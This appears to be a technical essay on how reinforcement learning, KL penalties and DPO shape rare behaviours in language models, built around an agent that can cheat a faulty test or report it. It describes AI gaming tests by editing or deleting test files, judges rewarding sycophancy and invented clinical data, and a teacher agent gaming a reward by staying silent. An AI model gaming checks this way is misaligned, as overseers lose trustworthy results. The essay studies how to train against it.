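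Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a model that answers trivia questions after the user has endorsed a wrong answer. They restricted it to two answers per question so that they could compute the exponential tilt exactly. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user. At a penalty strength equivalent to β = 0.25, the tilt raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using the same number of labels on envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%.

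A second experiment trained a small model to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded documented vital signs, including invented ones. The share of notes containing three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the judge was corrected with eight labelled notes from the base model, but fell to 1.0% when the eight notes came from the envelope. The expert was another language model, not a physician, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger judge more directly than clinical quality.

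This approach looks more useful for reporting than a chi-squared penalty, because it doesn't cap the rate of a rare behaviour and it targets the errors that would make a low β dangerous. But the theory assumes the judge is already close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify. It also treats training as an exact exponential tilt, so it doesn't cover whether training would find the reports.

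### Unsafe novelty and safe novelty

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a strong penalty, which excludes rare behaviour, may not even provide safety. Their reference model is a Bayesian imitator, which learns to predict trusted people's behaviour by weighing every possible explanation of it, giving more weight to simpler ones.

When something happens that has never happened before, the imitator has no evidence about what the people it imitates would do next. Their past behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that they act normally until this event and then follow some quite different simple rule. The imitator must therefore give that hypothesis some probability, even if the people would never act that way. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability.

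The divergence this requires depends on the length of the program needed to describe the switch. If the description adds 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original explanation's weight. Following the new rule from then on therefore requires a total divergence of at most about 14 nats, however long the task lasts. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

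They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open base model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They first tried a fixed β, but a strong penalty stopped the agent from learning, and the reward outweighed a weaker one once the agent found a high-reward strategy. So they instead gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation.

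With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to switch to silence, and staying silent then took little further divergence. With 10 nats, it did the same less completely. A GPT-3.5 judge rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. The experiment shows that a modest budget can permit a strange and persistent change in behaviour, although silence is hardly catastrophic and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

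KL divergence depends on probabilities and not on whether a behaviour is safe, so a penalty can exclude safe novelty even though a 10-nat budget is enough for a silent teacher. A budget that allows one behaviour also allows any other that is equally improbable under the reference model, and the reward determines which appears. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, 10 nats allows a rate of at most 76%, while 20 nats is more than enough for 100%. Tightening the budget to 2 nats would restrict the silent teacher much more, but it would also limit equally rare honest reports to 18%.

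Cohen and colleagues' argument also somewhat weakens the worry that anchored fine-tuning can't reach safe behaviour the base model rarely produces. "Stop and report any test that contradicts the specification" is a short rule too. If a base model tends to keep following such a rule once it has started, adopting it might take one early switch and little divergence afterwards. A safe response that requires different judgement at every step would not have this advantage.

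Their own remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If the set includes the correct model, any action the people would never take gets a probability of zero. They concede that this could limit the potential of superhuman systems, and that nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. One clear advantage for the faulty test is that stopping to ask a person is built in, so training doesn't have to make it common.

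### What still anchors training at β = 0

Removing the penalty changes which policy is optimal, but training still starts from the same model. In an idealized algorithm, each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · r), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After T updates, the policy is exactly the exponential tilt with β = 1/(ηT), so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. With η = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for reports, 1,000 updates give the same policy as a penalty of β = 0.1, with a reporting rate of 2.2%. Another 1,000 updates raise the rate to 99.8%.

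Even with unlimited training, the final policy depends on the starting model. If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, because each update multiplies both by the same factor. The algorithm therefore approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to the highest-reward responses. Of all the policies that always earn the highest reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Real training also uses a finite number of samples, which makes the result depend even more on the starting model.

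In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for this bias in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, across dozens of training settings. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. As the models trained this way improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with a substantial drop in those scores.

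Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the reason in a smaller experiment, where a network learned to label images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language models. When they gave SFT the correct labels with the smallest possible divergence, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on how far the trained model ended up from the original, and learning from the model's own samples tends to keep that distance small.

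They measure the reversed KL divergence, which is only 2.3 nats when the probability of a report rises from one in a million to 90%. So a rare behaviour could have become common even where their results show a small divergence.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether the penalty limits forgetting in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. On an arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Two of those tasks were safety tests, so the behaviour that reinforcement learning preserves includes existing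 safe behaviour.

Their results fit the explanation based on the model's own samples better than the one based on KL divergence. Across their runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. One small Llama model moved 70.6 nats under reinforcement learning on the puzzle and showed no forgetting, but it moved 61.1 nats under SFT on instructions and lost 26.2 points. In a simulation with simple bell curves, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the target was far from the starting distribution. A behaviour that the reference model almost never shows may be closer to that case than to the ordinary tasks in either study.

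A model can still learn to report despite this bias. If only reports earn full reward, even the nearest successful policy reports every time, with a divergence of 13.8 nats. The bias has a larger effect when a more common response earns the same reward.

Developers of agents have begun to limit a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy that training is updating. Lambert explains that the two can differ in long tasks with many tool calls. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instability increased after 10 turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe removed it (β = 0). Newer methods discard updates from tokens on which the two copies differ too much. This keeps each step small, but the generating copy is also updated during training, so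 these methods don't limit the total distance from the reference model.

### What DPO leaves unconstrained

DPO has a β and a reference model in its formula, which suggests that its anchor works like the penalty in reinforcement learning. But in its usual form it trains on a fixed set of response pairs and never samples from the model. For each pair, the loss depends only on

β · ln[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β · ln[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]

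where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. Multiplying both of their probabilities under π by the same number leaves this difference unchanged.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of almost one half each, and a third response, C, one in a million. The data compare only A and B. A policy that gives A 60% and B 40% has the same loss as one that gives A 6%, B 4% and C 90%, although the second policy is about 12 nats from the reference model. The loss is also the same whether C is safe behaviour, such as an honest report, or unsafe behaviour, such as deleting a test file.

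Song, Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger version of this in *The Importance of Online Data*. A DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite even if the policy's implied reward is accurate on the responses that the reference model produces. This can happen when the reference model gives some responses zero probability. DPO matches penalized reinforcement learning only if its implied reward is right for every possible response, including those absent from the data. Reinforcement learning can measure and control the divergence because it samples from the policy it is training.

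If the reference model produces a report once in a million responses, a dataset of 100,000 pairs drawn from it has only an 18% chance of containing one. Without an example, any change in the reporting rate is a side effect of what the network learned from other responses. Song and colleagues show that this generalization can raise the probability of good responses that never appeared in the data, but in other conditions DPO can raise the probability of bad ones. Their alternative, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model. On a summarization task, it had a higher win rate than DPO and a smaller divergence from the reference model. The fresh samples need no human labels, so the penalty limits drift but gives no signal about which rare responses to make more common.

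## Finding a rare behaviour during training

With β = 0.05, the optimal policy reports the faulty test 99.8% of the time, even if the reference model does so only once in a million attempts. Training may never reach this policy, because each update depends on the model's own responses, and at the start almost none of them report the test.

### One update with 16 responses

For each prompt, GRPO and its variants sample a group of, say, 16 responses from the model, and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. It then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

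Suppose a report scores 1 and any other response scores 0. If exactly one of the 16 responses is a report, its advantage is 15/16 and that of each other response is −1/16, so the update makes reports more likely. If there is no report, all 16 scores equal the average and every advantage is zero. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPE* that the update for that prompt is then zero, and that larger batches of prompts or longer training don't help.

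If one response in a million contains a report, about 16 in every million groups of 16 responses will contain one. A run of 1,000 updates with 64 groups each samples about a million responses and has a 64% chance of producing at least one report. The KL penalty can't make up for this. It has no effect on the first update, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and afterwards it only pulls the policy back towards the reference.

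If the grader counts passed tests instead, a group with four cheating attempts and twelve honest failures has unequal scores, so the update makes cheating more likely.

Groups without a single success are common. When Qu and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a large set of mathematics problems, it solved fewer than half of them at least once in 32 attempts each. Some training systems discard groups with no successes to save computation, which removes the hardest problems from training.

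Qu and colleagues tried several standard remedies on hard problems, including an entropy bonus and letting rare successes change the model more in a single update. Neither of these made noticeably more problems solvable, and both made the model's choice of words increasingly random. Rewarding the model for succeeding at least once in k attempts did worse than ordinary training, and larger values of k did worse still, because the model still can't learn from this objective without a success.

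### Why learning time grows like 1/p

Now imagine an algorithm that computes the exact average update, as if it had sampled infinitely many responses. Let θ be the log-odds of a report and p its probability. With a reward of 1 for reports and 0 for everything else, the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Training that follows this slope moves θ at the rate

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

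A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from a starting rate p₀ to 50% gives the time

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 · ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀]

When p₀ is small, the first term makes up nearly all of the total. One unit of time is 1 divided by the learning rate, measured in updates, so at a learning rate of 0.001 it is 1,000 updates.

| Starting rate | Groups of 16 with at least one report | Time to 50%, policy gradient | Time to 50%, idealized update |
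|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,013 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 1,000,027 | 13.8 |

The last column uses the idealized algorithm from the discussion of training at β = 0, which multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · r). Under this algorithm, the behaviour's log-odds rise at a constant rate, however rare the behaviour is. A policy gradient weights each response by how often the model produces it, so reporting increases slowly while it is rare. Half of the million units pass while the reporting rate rises from one in a million to two in a million, and 99.9% pass before it reaches one in a thousand.

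A penalty changes the speed to p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(θ − θ₀)], where θ₀ is the starting log-odds and Δ is the extra reward for a report. The term in brackets is zero at the exponential tilt, but at the start it equals Δ for every β. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the rate that training converges to without speeding up the early stages, and doubling Δ only doubles the speed at the start.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. When one response in 16 succeeds, this makes the update about four times as large. But the chance that a group contains a success is proportional to p, so learning time still grows like 1/p.

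Real networks can do better than this once they have an example. They share parameters across prompts and wordings, so one accurate report can make many similar ones more likely. When Qu and colleagues trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until a chance success, and the model then learned quickly. Getting the first few examples is probably a larger obstacle than learning from them.

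### When a common behaviour pays almost as well

A third option can make the wait much longer. In a softmax policy with a separate score for each option, each score changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage (Mei and Osband, 2026, *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*).

Suppose reports earn a reward of 1.0, cheats 0.9 and honest failures 0.1, and the model initially produces them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The average reward is 0.149, so reports have the largest advantage (0.851, against 0.751 for cheats). But cheats are five times as common, so their score rises more than four times as fast. As cheats become the dominant behaviour, the average reward approaches 0.9 and the advantage of reports shrinks to about 0.1.

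*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a simulation that starts from the same probabilities. Training first moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it, even with exact gradients. When the starting probabilities of the best and second-best options were swapped, training came close to the optimum within 100 updates.

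Mei and Osband propose ignoring or shrinking the updates from worse-than-average responses, especially rare ones. In their theory, this removes the trap, but their guarantee requires the best option to have a fair share of the probability not taken by the dominant option. A one-in-a-million report alongside frequent cheating doesn't meet that condition.

### Accurate rewards that barely vary

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects slow learning to low reward variance, meaning that the reward varies little among the policy's own responses. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. If reports earn a reward of 1 and other responses earn 0, the variance is p(1 − p), or about one in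 a million. The bound then gives a factor of only 100, much weaker than the 1/p calculation, but it applies to any language model that chooses tokens through softmax. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps.

One experiment used a perfectly accurate reward model whose variance had been lowered by narrowing the gaps between scores without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these scores improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate scores that varied more. One of the less accurate reward models ranked only 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly, but its reward variance was nearly six times that of the perfectly accurate one. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner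 under the inaccurate reward models and could decline.

A grader that recognizes every honest report has the same weakness if it gives cheats and honest failures equal scores. If the model cheats in half of its attempts, scoring honest failures 0.5 higher than cheats would raise the score variance from about 0.000001 to 0.06. Training would then quickly reduce cheating, but it still couldn't reinforce honest reporting until the model produced an honest report.

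### How many samples an algorithm needs

A better algorithm might search for reports instead of waiting for them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much this can help. In its framework, an algorithm can use the model only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one response, along with a list of numbers, called features, that describes the response. In the stronger version, the algorithm can also set the policy's parameters before each sample. The paper counts these sampling calls separately from requests for a reward, which may require a person's judgement.

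They define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference model:

C = max π\*(y)/π₀(y)

This is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the reference model before a high-reward response appears by chance. Their main result is that any algorithm that avoids requesting rewards for a large share of all possible responses needs, in the worst case, a number of sampling calls on the order of

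min{C, exp(R/β)}

where R is the range of the rewards. The second term is also a ceiling on C, since the exponential tilt can't multiply a probability by more than that.

For the one-in-a-million report, C is about 998,000 at β = 0.05 but about 21,600 at β = 0.1, where the optimal policy seldom reports. These numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. When R = 1, the second term in the formal theorem is exp(1/(2β)), or about 22,000 at β = 0.05. The third term grows exponentially with the number of features.

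In the proof, only one response among many has a high reward, and the algorithm doesn't know which. It can guess parameters that would make this response common, but a guess helps only if it points in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Without such a guess, the algorithm has to draw about C responses from the reference model.

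Selective exploration can reduce the number of reward labels needed. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses but at first requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier labels don't cover. It then uses those labels to decide which further responses to try. The number of labels depends on the number of features and the required accuracy, but not on C. The number of samples still grows with C, because the algorithm must generate a response before it can check whether the response is unusual. A laboratory could have people read a small, varied selection of a million transcripts, but it would still have to generate the million. If a program checks for reports, labelling takes little effort and the saving matters less.

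Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no method that explores only with policies from the trained class can guarantee both few labels and a reasonable running time. This limit applies to methods that just add an exploration bonus to the training loss. SpannerSampling avoids it by doing extra sampling and filtering when it generates responses.

All of this assumes a linear softmax policy class:

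π_θ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β)

Here φ(y) is the fixed list of features, θ is the trainable weights, and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. This resembles a network in which training changes only the last layer. Training a whole network changes its features too, so learning from one success may affect more of the model's other responses than the theory allows. The theory also requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy. The bound doesn't apply if a developer supplies examples from outside the model.

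Coverage can be much better for single steps than for whole tasks. For example, the agent that should leave the test files alone for 20 steps does so half the time at each step. The ratio for a whole task can approach 2²⁰, or about a million, but it never exceeds 2 at any single step. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, and the computation it needs depends on the ratio per step. The algorithm must be able to return to earlier points in a task, and the optimal policy must have the same linear softmax form at every step.

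### Hard prompts and rewards for each step

The behaviour may also be common on some prompts and very rare on others. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) describes this variation with a likelihood quantile, Q(ε), where ε is an acceptable average error rate. On a fraction ε of the prompts, the base model's probability of giving the correct response is below Q(ε).

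If the grader scores only finished responses, the number of rewards that training needs is roughly

[1/Q(ε) + 1/ε]/γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The margin γ measures how clearly the best parameters separate the correct next token from the others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm in their setting can do much better.

Suppose the agent reports one time in ten on 90% of prompts and one time in a million on the rest. If the target is an average error rate of 15%, the quantile Q is one in ten and training is easy. Lowering the target to 5% means training has to improve some of the hard prompts, so Q falls to one in a million and 1/Q rises from 10 to a million. A developer who measured only the average reporting rate, 9%, would not foresee this increase.

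A reward after each step can eliminate most of this searching. Once the grader confirms that the first step is right, the algorithm can keep it and search for the second. With N steps and k options at each, the worst-case search falls from about kᴺ attempts to about N · k. If reporting takes four steps and the model chooses evenly among 32 options at each, finding the right sequence takes about a million complete attempts, but only about 128 tries if the grader confirms each step.

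In a simulation with 128-token responses, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested four kinds of prompt for which the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Rewarding only the finished response improved performance on none of them, while rewarding each token raised average performance across the four. The theory assumes fixed features, one correct response per prompt and a step grader that makes no mistakes. But a bug report has many acceptable wordings, so a developer would have to reward recognizable actions instead of particular tokens.

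In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how a behaviour's starting probability affects training by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time made little progress for 40 updates, then reached 99.9%. Two smaller models that started at 0.48% and 0.31% reached only 10.0% and 0.71%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the same two models reached 98.7% and 92.5% when supervised training first raised their starting rates to 14% and 8%. Models that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples stayed at zero.

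Partial credit helped in some of these cases. When Clay and colleagues rewarded text for being close to the quotation, the model that had reached 10.0% rose to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2%, while adding credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Even with partial credit, a model they had first trained to avoid the answer stayed at zero accuracy, though it learned some of the steps and its average partial score rose to about 0.6.

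### Starting from no successes at all

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model on a task it never solved. Each problem described a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes, and the model had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. They tried four methods: a version of GRPO, one method that encourages varied attempts, and two that score intermediate steps. All four ended with a success rate of zero.

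The step scores failed because both methods for computing them depended on eventual success. VinePPO has the model finish the problem several times from just before a step and from just after it, then compares the success rates. If every attempt fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. Rewarding Progress uses a second model to finish the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied second models that could solve the hard task about 65% or 85% of the time. At least half of the step scores were then nonzero early in training, but the trained model still failed and often began repeating itself. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second models behaved too differently from the one in training.

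Adding an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five nodes, let the ordinary algorithm succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learned skills from the easier problems, such as following a branch to its end and backtracking, and that these skills made success on the hard problems common enough to sample. A model trained only on the easier problems solved about 65% of the hard ones.

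Other easy problems didn't help. The model learned to try only two branches when trained on two branches of five nodes, and to look up the answer without searching when trained on five branches of two nodes. Mixing all the difficulty levels worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier tasks are useful. However, this result comes from one small model on one artificial task.

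Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. After training on a mix of 256 hard problems and 256 easier ones, their model could solve fewer of the hard problems than after training on the hard ones alone. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the tasks that already earn reward while progress on the others stalls. *Ray Interference* (2019) found that choosing 10% of actions at random lets even an incompetent policy learn something. This is much less promising for a language model, because random tokens would almost never form a bug report.

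The two results are compatible if easier tasks help only when they exercise the same skill as the hard ones. All the star networks require the same search, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common. In Qu and colleagues' tests with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, but still slowed learning.

For the faulty test, an easier task might include a comment giving the correct value next to the wrong expected value. If the base model reports one in ten of these faults, 81% of groups will contain at least one report. Later tasks can make the comment vaguer and then leave it out. The model could still learn to report only when there is a comment, or to blame the test whenever its code fails. The training set should therefore include sound tests with misleading comments, and the grader should penalize false reports.

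### When safe conduct can earn partial credit

A grader can give partial credit when it can recognize steps towards the safe behaviour and the model already takes those steps fairly often. In the four-step example, the first step is noticing the failure, and about 40% of groups of 16 will contain it, so training can begin immediately. A program can check whether the agent changed the test file, but judging whether it traced the fault correctly probably takes a person or another model.

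The complete behaviour also needs to score higher than any combination of partial credit and cheating. Suppose each of the four steps earns 0.25 and passing the tests earns another 0.6. An agent that earns 0.5 for tracing the fault and then cheats to pass the tests gets 1.1, while an honest report gets 1. Clay and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. A model that already produced the quotation fairly often was less reliable at learning to give it exactly when they also rewarded near misses. In their mathematics experiment, the rewards grew exponentially with each step.

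Reporting could also spread without a reward of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to predict how traits change during reinforcement learning, including traits that the reward does not target. In that equation, selection makes a trait more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward, meaning how much the two vary together. For a one-in-a-million behaviour and rewards from 0 to 1, this covariance can't exceed about one in a million, so the behaviour would hardly spread directly. A more common trait, such as mentioning problems openly, could spread much faster and might make reports more likely. Soubki and colleagues warn that undesirable traits can spread in the same way.

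Partial credit helps much less when nearly all of the rarity comes from one step. Suppose the model takes each of the first three steps half the time, but writes the report only once in 125,000 opportunities. The overall rate is still one in a million. Even if partial credit makes the first three steps certain, the rate rises only to one in 125,000, and a report appears in only about one group in 7,800. Admitting failure or asking for permission may often be like this, because the model can easily write the words but almost never does. Training then needs its first examples from another source, such as demonstrations or prompts that make the behaviour common.

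## Does reinforcement learning add behaviour or sharpen it?

Researchers have measured this best in mathematics, coding and puzzles, where a program can check huge numbers of answers. Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more accurate on these tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it only "sharpens" the model's distribution, so that correct answers it used to give occasionally become more common, or also "expands" it, so that the model can solve problems it could almost never solve before.

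### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all within a given budget. To estimate it for one problem, researchers sample n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With two correct answers among 256, pass@64 is about 44%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

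Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. After training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has risen from 10% to 80%, but the base model reaches 81% with 16 attempts per problem and solves nearly everything with 64. The trained model stays at 80% however many attempts it gets, so the two models' pass@k curves cross.

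Lucky guesses can inflate the score at large k. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. Guessing therefore explains some successes at large k, but not most.

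Failing to find any correct answer is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If all 64 sampled answers are wrong, the true success rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, or 1.2% if all 256 are wrong. A problem that looks newly solvable with this many samples may have gone from 1 success in 500 attempts to 1 in 20.

The result also depends on how researchers sample. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and discarded the least likely tokens at each step. They found that the base models did worse at temperatures above 1.0. A base model can also fail only because it does not use the required answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes one run in which better formatting accounted for much more of the gain than better reasoning did.

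### Crossing curves

Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, allowing 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. They ran similar comparisons on coding and on problems with images, starting from instruction-tuned models. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them in all three areas when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

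There is little sign that reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

The trade-off developed over 450 updates in a run on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The loss is small beside the gain in reliability, and it doesn't occur with every algorithm. Reinforce++, one of six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. But under every algorithm, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's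 pass@256, so even the sharpening was far from complete.

The KL penalty didn't protect the rarer solutions. With β = 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without a penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, because the penalty pulls the policy towards a model that solves more problems at large k. A model anchored to its reference may therefore not keep everything the reference could do.

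Other small-model experiments fit the same account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But longer training also modestly improved reasoning. After performance seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

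Developers of open models seldom publish their pretraining data, so it is usually unclear where the sharpened answers came from. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-answer sets. Reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. Training on grade-school problems also improved results on harder competition problems, so amplifying an old pattern can help with new tasks.

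### Does longer training expand the model's reach?

Many of the runs used as evidence for sharpening lasted only a few hundred updates. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and reported that this uncovered strategies that base models could not reach "even under extensive sampling".

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The method keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, and it discourages the policy from settling on a few answers too early. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so these results don't show what long training could do from a plain base model.

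Wu and colleagues retested two ProRL models along with several others. They compared each trained model with its starting model question by question, because a model can start solving some questions and stop solving others without its average changing. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
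|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

The OLMo comparison covered only mathematics, with 256 attempts per question. The other comparisons allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 1,024 to 16,384 in other domains.

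Some of these changes are due to chance. If two identical models each made 8,192 attempts at a question, with a 1 in 8,192 chance of success on each attempt, the question would count as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. But this kind of chance makes gains and losses equally likely, so it can't explain why ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

The evidence supports a narrower version of ProRL's claim. An earlier ProRL model still beat its starting model on three puzzle tasks when both had the most attempts, and 39 of the later model's 48 gains were outside mathematics. On many other tasks, training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28% on the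 first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

Training also made some unfamiliar solutions less likely. Wu and colleagues measured the probability that ProRL and its starting model assigned to reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, the typical probability per token fell from about 11% in the starting model to about 7% in ProRL. A behaviour that has not yet appeared in training can therefore become harder to find as training continues.

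### Facts that a model rarely recalls

A model may have the knowledge it needs but seldom express it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Zang and colleagues studied this with factual questions that models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training.

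Training raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30.2% to 46.4%, and Qwen's from 21.4% to 34.1%. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the originals did with 16 or 32. At 256 attempts the gap was much smaller, which suggests that the original models could already produce most of the recovered facts if given enough attempts.

The most useful training questions were ones the model had seemed unable to answer. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Questions the model got wrong all 128 times made up only about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the improvement from the full set. In a separate run, training on an equal number of questions that the model had answered correctly 3 to 64 times produced 70%. The model still occasionally answered the hardest questions correctly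 during training, and training reinforced each correct answer.

The improvement carried over to facts that training never rewarded. The trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the test questions that the original models never got right in 128 samples. This is encouraging for rare safe behaviour because it suggests that rewarding a few examples can make related behaviour more common elsewhere.

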